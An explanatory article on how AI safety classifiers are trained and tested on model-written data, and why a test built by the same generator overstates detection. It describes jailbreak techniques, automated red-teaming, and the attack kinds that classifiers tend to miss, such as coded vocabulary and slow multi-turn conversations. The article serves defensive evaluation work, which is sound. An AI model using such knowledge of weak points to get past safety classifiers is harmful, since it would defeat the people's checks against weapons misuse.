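# Training and testing a safety classifier on data from one synthetic generator

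## What a safety classifier does and why its training data is synthetic

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and decides whether to block it as misuse. The assistant is a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around that training, so developers add a second model to catch the misuse that gets through. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, compares its classifier for nuclear topics to an email spam filter. Because the two models are separate, a developer can change the classifier without changing the assistant.

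Early classifiers such as Llama Guard (2023) were trained on conversations that people collected and annotated. Much of the training data is now synthetic, meaning that other language models write both the attacks and the harmless requests.

### Reading the request, the answer, or both

An input classifier reads the user's request before the assistant answers it. An output classifier reads only the answer, and an exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request.

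Suppose a user asks which cleaning products should never be stored together, and why. The input classifier scores the question 0.08 for suspected misuse on a scale from 0 to 1, so the question goes through. As the assistant writes its answer, the output classifier scores the text so far after every token (a word or a piece of one). The score rises to 0.31 when the answer mentions the toxic fumes that some mixtures give off. If the system blocks only above 0.5, the user gets the whole answer. An exchange classifier would score the sentence about fumes together with the question, which makes it clear that the user is asking about safe storage.

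Output classifiers work token by token because assistants show their answers as they write them and can't retract a sentence the user has already read. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore trained theirs to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer would be harmful. They then tested whether it stopped answers early enough. Of 10,000 answers to attack prompts, 117 had already revealed something harmful by the time the classifier stopped them, according to a language model judge.

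Separate input and output classifiers can be evaded because neither reads the whole conversation. An attacker can get the assistant to word its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who has not read the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. People whom Anthropic paid to attack both systems found serious vulnerabilities in the new one less than half as often per attempt, though it cost about 50% more to run.

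### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

To turn the score into a decision, a developer has to choose a threshold $\tau$. The classifier blocks a conversation $x$ whenever its score $s(x)$ is greater than $\tau$.

Two numbers describe how well the rule works. The detection rate is the share of attacks the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. Both fall when the developer raises the threshold. The table shows this trade-off for an invented classifier on a day with a million harmless exchanges and 100 attacks.

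| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 2% | 95 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.5% | 88 | 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.05% | 70 | 500 |

At the lowest threshold, the system blocks about 210 innocent users for each attacker it stops. A detection rate is therefore of little use without a false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocks everything detects 100% of attacks. An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues set for maximum protection refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

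Developers usually fix the false-positive rate first and accept the resulting detection rate. For their later system, Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under set limits. One limit was a rise of no more than 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Cunningham and colleagues allowed 0.1% on WildChat, and their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial from December 2025. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. It is actually the share of all queries, but misuse is so rare that the two rates should be nearly equal.

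Some false alarms also matter more than others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini model instead of its text. When choosing a threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened.

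### Jailbreaks, and why universal ones matter most

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and draws out an answer the developer meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks work on only some questions. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain, and Sharma and colleagues also require its answers to be detailed and specific. It effectively gives the attacker a model without safeguards.

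To measure how close an attacker has come to that point, developers compare the guarded assistant's answer to a forbidden question with a baseline answer from a helpful-only model, which they have trained never to refuse. If the guarded assistant gives half as much detail, they count the attack as half successful.

The distinction matters most for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making one takes many steps. An AI model could help untrained people most, but they cannot tell a correct instruction from a wrong one, so they would need reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step.

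Sharma and colleagues roughly quantify this argument by modeling a process with a fixed number of steps that must all succeed. With answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's, a non-expert gets each step right 95% of the time. With half the detail, the chance is 50%. Over 50 steps, an attacker with a helpful-only model succeeds with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If the safeguards let full detail through on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, the chance per step drops to $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$, and the chance of completing all 50 steps is $0.77^{50}$, or about two in a million. The paper reports a median instead of this average and puts the reduction at about 100,000-fold.

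The 60% is generous to the attacker, since it pools all the attacks of the best single participant in the company's bug bounty. Other assumptions favor the safeguards. For example, the model treats the steps as independent, but a real person could notice a bad answer and ask again. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and the 100,000 is not meant as an estimate. The model is useful for showing how small losses at each step compound against an attacker who has only partial jailbreaks, while a universal jailbreak removes all those losses at once.

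### Why developers train on model-written examples

A classifier needs many thousands of labelled examples, and real examples of this kind of misuse are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt at weapons misuse, a developer would have to sort through 100 million conversations to find a thousand examples. The conversations are also private. Even for harmless examples, Sharma and colleagues used material from outside contractors instead of their users' chats.

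Secrecy adds to the difficulty for weapons. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year probing Claude, then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic could not show the agency its users' chats, and the agency could not show Anthropic its classified knowledge, so they used synthetic conversations that Anthropic generated from the agency's example prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and a company spokesperson told the outlet that the purpose was to protect privacy.

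Rules also change faster than people can label data. A dataset that somebody else collected reflects that person's policy, so a developer with a different policy has to label it again. With synthetic data, the developer edits the written rules and has a model produce new examples. Sharma and colleagues say they could adapt their classifiers this way whenever they noticed a weakness, without collecting data by hand. *BARRED* (2026) goes further and trains classifiers from only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples.

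Volume is another reason to use synthetic data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open input classifier from the company Astroware AI, describes a set of 1,259,451 prompts in 46 languages that covers 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless content. Few teams could write and label that many prompts by hand. Almost half of them are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because a classifier that has learned only to react to alarming words will block a salesman who plans to "kill it in the market". Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, similarly cite scarcity, privacy and the cost of annotation as reasons to use machine-written data in general.

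Developers have alternatives to synthetic data. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label their short attack prompts, and they took many of their harmless prompts from real traffic after removing personal details. But experts are expensive, and for weapons a developer would have to ask them to write the material the classifier is meant to suppress. A helpful-only model can write that material inside the company instead.

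*BARRED* lists lack of variety and wrong labels as drawbacks of synthetic data. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that model-written prompts tend to be too clean, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on biased or false synthetic data may fail in the real world.

### What a held-out test is meant to show

Developers normally catch such failures with held-out data, which they keep out of training and tuning and use only for testing. A classifier can score well on its training examples by memorising them, but a high score on examples it has never processed is evidence that it learned something more general. The test examples are kept out of tuning because picking the threshold that scores best on them fits the system to the test set.

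A detection rate is an average over some population of attacks. Let $P$ be the attacks that real users will send and $Q$ the source of the test examples. The developer wants the detection rate on $P$, but the test estimates the rate on $Q$. A larger test makes that estimate more precise but does not reduce the difference between $Q$ and $P$. The procedure assumes that test cases resemble what the classifier will meet in use. Kramár and colleagues did not want to rely on this assumption, so they made every test set differ in kind from the training data. For example, their harmless training traffic came from one Google product and their harmless test traffic from another.

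Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows both limits. On the synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the concerning queries and raised no false alarms. If about 150 of the prompts were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 2% from sampling error alone (top row of the table above). On live traffic, the classifier flagged some conversations that turned out to be about news from the Middle East. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data captures poorly, though it says the classifier still performed well. It had also refined the classifier using the agency's feedback about the test prompts, so the test prompts also influenced its tuning. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), synthetic prompts were used for training as well as testing, whereas Anthropic mentions them only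 for validation.

When the same language model writes the training and test examples, both sets can share the same patterns, gaps and interpretation of the rules, even if the test meets the formal requirement that none of its examples appear in the training set. A good score then shows at least that the classifier has learned to separate harmful from harmless examples as that model writes them. Whether it shows more depends on how closely the model's attacks and harmless requests match those of real people, which a developer cannot learn from the score.

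## How one model can write the training set and the test set

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a classifier that learns from model-written data. Sharma and colleagues describe how they made both the training data and the automated test, though they left out some details for security. Their first system, a prototype, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and outside participants attacked it in a bug bounty. Their second covers only chemical weapons, and they scored it automatically on what Anthropic describes as 10,000 synthetically generated jailbreak prompts. Language models helped with almost every step of making the training data and the test, but people supplied more of the test than the word "synthetic" suggests.

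### From written rules to training examples

The process starts with the team's constitution. For chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on them. The harmless part has three lists. The first covers ordinary chemistry, such as fermentation in food production, and the second covers harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as writing a grant proposal. The third covers harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier should block only chemical weapons.

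A helpful-only model then writes requests for every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. For the entry on fermentation, it might write a question about why bread dough rises faster in a warm kitchen and an answer about yeast. Another model call removes refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces. Each example gets its label from the rules and instructions that produced it. Sharma and colleagues do not describe people checking the labels.

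Augmentation creates more examples from these. The question about dough could be translated into Portuguese, paraphrased, or put to an assistant with different standing instructions. Some transformations put a request into the style of a known jailbreak, and the team also combined several transformations. A language model does the paraphrasing, but people designed the transformations. Sharma and colleagues credit two members of the team with a library of attack transformations "for data augmentation and evaluations", so the training data and the test drew on the same library.

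For the prototype, the team added automated red-teaming. The team gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden request from the synthetic data, and asked it for a new attack. The model first outlined a long conversation and then filled in each stage. Other model calls checked whether the target had refused and whether its answer was harmful. Successful attacks went into a pool of examples for later attempts.

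Many of these successful attacks were useless for training because the target's answer no longer addressed the forbidden question. Training on all of them made the classifiers refuse too much. The team therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question, and kept an attack only if the two answers overlapped enough. To balance the attacks, a model also wrote nearly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

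To reduce false alarms, the team added to the training data a fixed pool of harmless requests that came from an outside contractor rather than from the constitution. The prototype's pool came from datasets for preference modelling, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer.

The team then fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku into an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the request inside a prompt that describes the task, and it completes a sentence that says whether the conversation is harmful. The output classifier has to minimise

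$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

where $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens and $y$ is its label, with 1 for harmful. The sum adds a penalty after every token if the classifier's estimate of the final label is wrong. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model predicting ordinary text, which limits overfitting. Since every penalty in the sum depends on $y$, a wrong label on a 500-token answer pushes the classifier in the wrong direction 500 times.

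### Building the automated test

The test uses ten chemical-weapons questions that the team fixed in advance. It has about 10,000 attack prompts, or roughly 1,000 disguises per question, so it can reveal a lot about which disguises get past the classifier but much less about which subjects the classifier handles badly.

The team built the attacks by combining basic techniques from several sources. Some came from published research on jailbreaks, and others from the company's own red-teamers, who had found them while attacking prototypes. The rest were text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewriting by a language model. Some of the attacks were designed to beat classifiers. The published and red-team techniques strengthen the test because they did not come from the generator.

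But the training pipeline also used known jailbreak styles, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some transformations appear in both the training and test sets. To address this, they assembled a subset of 5,681 attempts whose methods were not used in the training augmentation.

The team then filtered the attacks by having a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each disguised question. They discarded the prompt if the answer did not sufficiently match the answer to the plain question. This step makes sense because an attack that scrambles the question beyond recognition tests nothing. But it also limits the test to attacks that one Claude model could follow and that another model call recognised as successful. A cipher too hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be excluded, even if a later model could read it.

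Grading is automated too. The team sampled five answers to each question from a helpful-only model, and a language model turned each answer into a list of key phrases grouped by topic. It then merged the lists into one rubric. If the helpful-only answers cover $\alpha$ topics of the rubric on average, an attack has to draw out at least

$$\max\left(2, \left\lceil \alpha/4 \right\rceil\right)$$

topics to succeed. With an average of 8 topics, 2 are enough, whereas the bug bounty required half the average, or 4. Before counting, a model translates encoded answers back into plain English, and after counting, another call confirms that the answer addresses the original question. The low bar works against the classifier, since it counts many partial answers as successful attacks, though the grader sometimes confused general knowledge with usable instructions.

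The prompt for writing the key phrases lists harmful topics in almost the same words as the constitution, so the rules that defined harm in the training data also influenced what counted as harm in the test. If the rules omit a type of dangerous detail, it could be missing from both the training data and the test.

On this test, the guarded system blocked over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the same assistant without classifiers. The false-alarm test was more independent because it used 5,000 real conversations from Anthropic's chat service, which neither the generator nor the contractor had written. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on those conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

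### Tuning on the test attacks

Sharma and colleagues took the attacks for their threshold search from what they call "our jailbreaking dataset". Besides their limit for multi-turn conversations, they allowed false positives on up to 5% of single-turn WildChat requests and a rise of up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

The phrase "our jailbreaking dataset" most naturally refers to the attack set they had just described, which is also the set they report results on. They do not say that they chose the thresholds on one part of it and measured the detection rate on another. They call attacks "held-out" when the attack methods were absent from the training augmentation, but such attacks can still influence the thresholds.

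The direct effect on the score is probably small, because fitting only two thresholds leaves little room for memorising examples. If the 10,000 attacks were independent, the sampling error of a 95% detection rate would be about 0.2 percentage points, but they are not independent, because they share ten questions.

The mix of attacks could matter more. The input and output classifiers share the limits on false positives, so lowering the threshold on one leaves less room to lower it on the other. If most attacks in the set were easy to catch from the request, the search would choose a low input threshold and leave the output threshold higher. The system would then be weaker against attackers who mainly disguise the answer than the test results suggest.

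The test may also have influenced the training data. Sharma and colleagues recommend an evaluation set that suits "hill climbing", meaning repeated changes to a system that each raise its score, and they recommend updating the constitution when evaluations reveal a weakness. Both are sensible ways to improve a classifier. But if a developer adds a rule because some test attacks got through, and then generates training data from that rule, the test is no longer independent of the training set, even if no example appears in both. Sharma and colleagues do not describe a separate set of attacks kept unused until the final test.

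### Which ingredients changed the score

The team also measured how much individual parts of the training data contributed. The largest reported effect came from the harmless examples that the model wrote from the harmless constitution. Adding them to the fixed pool of harmless requests improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks. Suppose a classifier trained without them scores a question about soap-making at 0.7. To keep false positives within the limit, the developer has to raise the threshold above 0.7, and an attack that scores 0.6 now gets through. A classifier that has learned that soap is harmless can use a lower threshold. Removing any one of the three harmless lists reduced performance, especially for the output classifier. In preliminary experiments, adding harmless categories that an earlier version had wrongly blocked also reduced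 false positives.

More training data and larger classifiers each raised the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Additional transformations also generally helped, in an experiment that used a quarter of the training data. In another experiment, the classifier improved as more examples from the training set were added to its prompt, with its weights unchanged.

These gains have two possible explanations. More examples teach the classifier more about the policy, which would help against any attacker, but they also give it more practice with the generator's style, which helps most when the test shares that style. The experiments cannot separate the two effects. The comparison with simpler defences has the same problem, because the fine-tuned classifiers trained on many transformations from the library also used in the evaluations, while a classifier with only written instructions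 did not.

Automated red-teaming improved the prototype, but the team dropped the data it produced from the second system because preliminary experiments showed that the harmless questions were too similar to the harmful categories, which made the training data noisier. As a result, the second system learned attack styles mainly from transformations the team had designed, without new attacks invented by a model. Cunningham and colleagues still list automated red-teaming as a possible way to improve the training data.

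Classifiers also did better when they started from a Claude model that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text than when they started from a finished assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant's safety training conflicts with a narrow policy. For example, it may lead the classifier to treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

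### Where other classifiers get their data

Several older open classifiers were trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgments about the harmlessness of model answers. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares safety classifiers, lists HH-RLHF and in-house data as training sources for the first three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and for Google's ShieldGemma.

*Granite Guardian* (2024), a report on IBM's classifier, describes a mix of public data, synthetic data and human annotation. Its developers first took prompts from HH-RLHF, had three models answer them and sent 7,000 prompt-answer pairs to human annotators. They then used early versions of the classifier to label more of the collection. In the final phase, people also annotated the synthetic examples, a check that Anthropic's pipeline does not appear to include.

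*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a pipeline much closer to Anthropic's. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a family of open classifiers on 1.19 million examples, some human-annotated and some synthetic. The team split its policy into fine categories, collected starter prompts for each and had language models write more. Many unsafe prompts have a safe counterpart with similar wording. Assistants with safety training rarely write unsafe answers, so the team got those from base models, which have had only pretraining and serve the same purpose as Anthropic's helpful-only model.

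Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. Their votes had an F1 score above 0.9 out of 1 when compared with human annotators' labels. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

The table compares the classifiers by the source of their training and test data.

| Classifier | Year | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, versions 1 to 3 | 2023–24 | HH-RLHF and in-house data (13,997 examples for version 1) | Version 3: public sets, tested alongside Qwen3Guard |
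| ShieldGemma | 2024 | HH-RLHF and in-house data (10,500 examples) | Public sets, tested alongside Qwen3Guard |
| WildGuard | 2024 | WildGuardTrain (86,759 examples) | Public sets, tested alongside Qwen3Guard, including WildGuardTest from WildGuard's own developers |
| Constitutional Classifiers, second system | 2025 | Model-written from a constitution, plus a contractor's harmless requests | Composed attacks on ten questions, plus real conversations for false alarms |
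| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Human-annotated and model-written (1.19 million examples) | Mostly public sets from other groups, plus some in-house sets |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 2026 | Same synthetic method, with a constitution for four weapon types | About 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose exchanges never entered training |
| Gemini probes | 2026 | Expert-curated attacks, with many harmless prompts from real traffic | Sets that differ in kind from the training data |

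Qwen3Guard, Constitutional Classifiers++ and the Gemini probes have the clearest tests on data from a different source, but even there the training and test data are not completely separate. The Qwen Team does not say where all of its starter prompts and human-annotated examples came from, so some may come from the same public collections as the tests. It also made its Chinese tests by translating English benchmarks with its own translation model, which it had used to translate the training data.

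The team's in-house tests deserve more caution. On its Chinese set about politically sensitive topics, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 out of 100 on prompts in its strict mode, while the best competitor, PolyGuard, scored 48.3. On a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest, the two scored 88.0 and 87.2. The gap on the political set may exist because the other developers never meant to block this category, or because Qwen3Guard had trained on similar data. The Qwen Team does not explain how it wrote the set, so we can't tell from the scores why the gap is so large.

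Tests from other groups have a different weakness, because each group labels its data by its own rules. Qwen3Guard handles this with a "controversial" label that users can treat as safe or unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the largest version scores 68.8 if controversial prompts count as unsafe and 81.3 if they count as safe. The Qwen Team says it picks the better mode for each benchmark, which is another form of tuning on the test. Picking this way gives an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt sets, but using either mode throughout would give about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

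Several newer projects use model judgments to clean their training data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a filter that has several language models vote on each example and discards it if the majority confidently disagrees with its label. *BARRED* has models debate whether an example fits the policy, and reports that this check was essential to the quality of the data. Its fine-tuned classifiers, with 3 billion parameters, matched or beat much larger models on four tasks. Such filters can remove careless mistakes, but they will approve a mistake if all the judges misread a rule in the same way as the generator.

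*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead describes a dataset assembled from existing safety collections and relabelled in two phases, with people deciding the final labels. The relabelling applies consistent rules to data from many sources, but the same people's reading of those rules then affects every label.

Cunningham and colleagues kept Anthropic's synthetic training method for Constitutional Classifiers++ but took the test attacks from a different source. They set the thresholds for this comparison using only harmless WildChat conversations, so the attacks did not influence the thresholds. However, they used the test set to choose the weights for averaging two classifiers' scores, picking those that let the fewest attacks through. For the best combination, equal weights did almost as well, so this choice probably made little difference to the result.

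## Why a test from the same generator misses the generator's gaps

Human attackers cost far more than a generator that can write a new test set overnight. But they provide information that a same-generator test cannot provide at any size, mainly because the test leaves out the same kinds of attack as the training data.

### The score as a weighted average

Sort attacks into kinds and number them $i = 1, 2, \dots$ Let $q_i$ be the share of the generator's attacks that belong to kind $i$, $p_i$ the share of real attackers' attempts that do, and $r_i$ the share of kind $i$ that the classifier catches. The test score and the real detection rate are then

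$$D_{\text{test}} = \sum_i q_i r_i, \qquad D_{\text{real}} = \sum_i p_i r_i .$$

Only the weights differ. Training on the generator's attacks raises $r_i$ most where $q_i$ is high, because the training data contains thousands of examples of those kinds and few or none of the others. The test then gives the most weight to the kinds the classifier learned best.

The table shows an invented example with five kinds of attack. Direct requests ask outright for forbidden content, and known templates wrap the request in published jailbreak wording. Slow multi-turn attacks spread the request over a long conversation, and coded vocabulary replaces the telltale words.

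| Kind of attack | Share of test ($q$) | Share of real attacks ($p$) | Caught ($r$) | Missed per 10,000 test attacks | Missed per 10,000 real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40% | 20% | 99% | 40 | 20 |
| Known templates | 35% | 25% | 98% | 70 | 50 |
| Translated or encoded | 24% | 20% | 97% | 72 | 60 |
| Slow multi-turn | 1% | 20% | 60% | 40 | 800 |
| Coded vocabulary | 0% | 15% | 30% | 0 | 1,050 |
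| All | 100% | 100% | | 222 | 1,980 |

The classifier scores 97.8% on the test but catches 80.2% of real attacks, so it misses about nine times as many as the developer expects. The test's margin of error, 0.3 percentage points either way with 10,000 cases, does not account for this difference.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a similar problem with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To predict how often the software will fail, engineers need test cases that statistically match the emergencies it will face, and results from one environment do not carry over to another. Attackers make the problem harder for a safety classifier because they look for inputs it handles badly.

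A second way of writing the difference between the two rates shows why the shared source matters so much. Let $w_i = q_i/p_i$, which is above 1 for kinds that the test over-represents. If every kind in the test also occurs among real attacks, then

$$D_{\text{test}} - D_{\text{real}} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\, r_i = \operatorname{Cov}_p(w_i, r_i),$$

where the covariance is taken over real attacks. In the example it is 0.176, the 17.6 points between the two rates. A test from an unrelated source may be just as unrepresentative, but it has no particular reason to over-represent the kinds that this classifier learned best. Its error could go either way. When one generator writes both sets, the covariance is usually positive because training made it so.

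### What reweighting can repair

A developer who knew the real shares $p_i$ could sort the test attacks by kind and recompute the average with the right weights. This would help with slow multi-turn attacks, but the test contains only 100 of them, so the 60% has a margin of about 10 points either way. That margin adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the reweighted total.

Sorting by kind is worthwhile even without the real shares. Those 100 cases accounted for 40 of the 222 misses, which a developer would notice in a breakdown but not in the overall score.

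Reweighting can't estimate the detection rate for coded vocabulary, because the test set contains no examples of it. The other four kinds of attack contribute 75.7 percentage points to the real detection rate. Coded vocabulary makes up 15% of real attacks, and the classifier might catch anywhere from none to all of those, so the developer knows only that the real rate lies between 75.7% and 90.7%.

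That range assumes the developer knows that coded vocabulary exists and how common it is. A developer who had never thought of it would spread the weights over the other four kinds and get 89.1%, about 9 points too high. The error would be hard to notice because the list of kinds would not show that one was missing.

The real share of each kind of attack also changes, because an attacker who fails with a known template can try something else. One who tries all five kinds will settle on coded vocabulary, where the classifier catches 30% of attempts. For that attacker, the relevant number is the lowest $r_i$, not an average, and this matters most for universal jailbreaks.

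### Missing kinds, wrong labels and the generator's style

The example shows only the coverage gap, which is one effect of the shared source. In it, the labels are right and the generator's version of each kind is as hard to catch as a human's. If either condition fails, the score can be too high even when the generator covers every kind in the right proportions.

Coverage gaps come from omissions in the list of attack styles people give the generator, from the tendencies of the model that writes the examples, and from filters that discard attacks the model can't follow. The generator can also miss kinds of harmless requests. If $r_i$ is instead the false-positive rate for harmless requests of kind $i$, the same formula shows how Anthropic's nuclear classifier could raise false alarms on live traffic but not in testing.

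Wrong labels can inflate the test score when the training and test sets contain the same mistake. Suppose a policy bans help with forged documents, but the generator applies the rule only to documents made from scratch, so it labels requests to alter a genuine certificate as harmless. Of 10,000 harmful test requests, 500 have this wrong label. The classifier catches 97% of the 9,500 with the right label but, having learned the same mistake, only 5% of the other 500. Its measured catch rate is 97%, because the test counts only requests labeled harmful, but it catches 92.4% of all 10,000.

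The test would also count 500 extra false alarms against a better classifier that blocked all 500 altered-certificate requests. If the test has 10,000 truly harmless requests and each classifier blocks 50 of them, the measured false-positive rate is 0.7% for the classifier that learned the mistake and 5.2% for the one that did not. A developer choosing by this rate would pick the worse classifier, and more examples from the same generator would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

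A classifier may learn a generator's style instead of harm if the style is easier to learn. For example, a generator may write its attacks in complete sentences, with similar openings and lengths. If the harmless examples are written differently, or some come from another source, the classifier can separate harmful from harmless examples by style. It will do the same on the test, because the test examples have the same style.

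The formula then needs two detection rates for each kind, one for the generator's attacks and one for people's. Suppose that in the example the detection rates for direct, template and translated attacks are each 4 points lower when people write them. The test score stays at 97.8%, while the real detection rate falls from 80.2% to 77.6%. Reweighting can't correct this, because every rate being weighted was measured on the generator's text.

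In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found evidence that classifiers learn where text comes from. He trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could get their labels right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

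Fomin also checked which features the main classifiers relied on by leaving out one dataset at a time and retraining. Between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts, whose weight shrank sharply or changed sign when a particular dataset was missing. The 96.6% result shows how easily a classifier can use the source as a substitute for harm. It is weak evidence of how strong a single generator's style is, because the datasets differ in subject and attack method as well as style, and Fomin did not compare one generator with another.

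A developer can partly separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. If people reword the test attacks without changing their kind or meaning and the detection rate drops, the classifier was probably relying on the generator's style. If experts relabel a sample of the test and disagree with the generator, the generator's labels are the problem. Coverage gaps are the hardest to find, because the developer has to look at attacks that somebody else thought of.

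### What a pass is worth

Developers usually run a test to decide whether to release a classifier, so it helps to ask how much a pass should change their minds. Call a classifier gapped if it has a serious weakness that real attackers would find, and sound if it does not. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a classifier is gapped after it passes:

$$P(\text{gap} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{gap})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{gap})}{P(\text{gap})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{gap}) + P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}$$

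Suppose the developer thinks a classifier is as likely as not to have a serious gap, and that a sound classifier passes the synthetic test 95% of the time. A gapped classifier passes 10% of the time if the test is independent of the training data, and 85% of the time if the test has the same gap as the training data. In a campaign of human attacks, 90% of sound classifiers and 20% of gapped ones pass. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 gapped and 1,000 sound classifiers.

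| What the classifier has passed | Gapped classifiers left | Sound classifiers left | Chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Independent synthetic test | 100 | 950 | 9.5% |
| Same-generator test | 850 | 950 | 47% |
| Human campaign only | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| Independent synthetic test and human campaign | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Same-generator test and human campaign | 170 | 855 | 17% |

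Passing the same-generator test lowers the chance of a gap only from 50% to 47%. Adding the human campaign lowers it to 17%, but the human campaign alone would have lowered it to 18%. An independent synthetic test would have lowered that 18% to 2.3%. The two synthetic tests could have the same size, number of attack styles and score, so a developer can't tell from the results which one was run.

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio of the sound classifier's pass rate to that of a classifier with a gap, and little on the sound classifier's pass rate alone. That ratio is 9.5 for the independent test and about 1.1 for the same-generator test. A pass on the same-generator test is weak evidence even with a lower prior. If the developer starts by thinking a gap is 20% likely, a pass lowers that only to 18%.

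A failure is more informative than a pass. Of the classifiers that fail the same-generator test, 150 have gaps and 50 are sound, so a failure raises the chance of a gap from 50% to 75%. The test is a reasonable early check because a classifier that can't catch attacks like those it trained on is unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones. A developer can find that out before paying anyone to attack it.

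The calculation multiplies the pass rates of the synthetic test and the human campaign, which is valid only if the two results are independent given whether the classifier has a gap. If the human attackers mainly try templates that the generator also uses, they are more likely to miss a weakness that the synthetic test missed, and the real chance of a gap is higher than 17%.

### Dependent evidence in software safety

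Engineers met this problem decades ago when they tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program. The versions would run side by side and vote, so a single team's mistake would be outvoted. The engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that hope is justified. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. The chance that two independently written versions both fail on an input from a real user is

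$$E[\theta(x)^2] = E[\theta(x)]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(x)).$$

The first term on the right is what we would get if the versions failed independently. The variance adds to this and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Some inputs are almost always harder than others, so versions written by separate teams tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate. Later experiments found that the versions' failures were strongly dependent.

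*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. These teams may find different inputs hard, which lowers the chance that several versions fail at once.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to the search for faults in a single program, which is closer to testing a classifier. Suppose a program is equally likely to have either of two faults. One method of testing misses the first fault 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time, so on average it misses half. If two runs of the method were independent, both would miss the fault 25% of the time. The true figure is

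$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^2 + 0.9^2) = 0.41.$$

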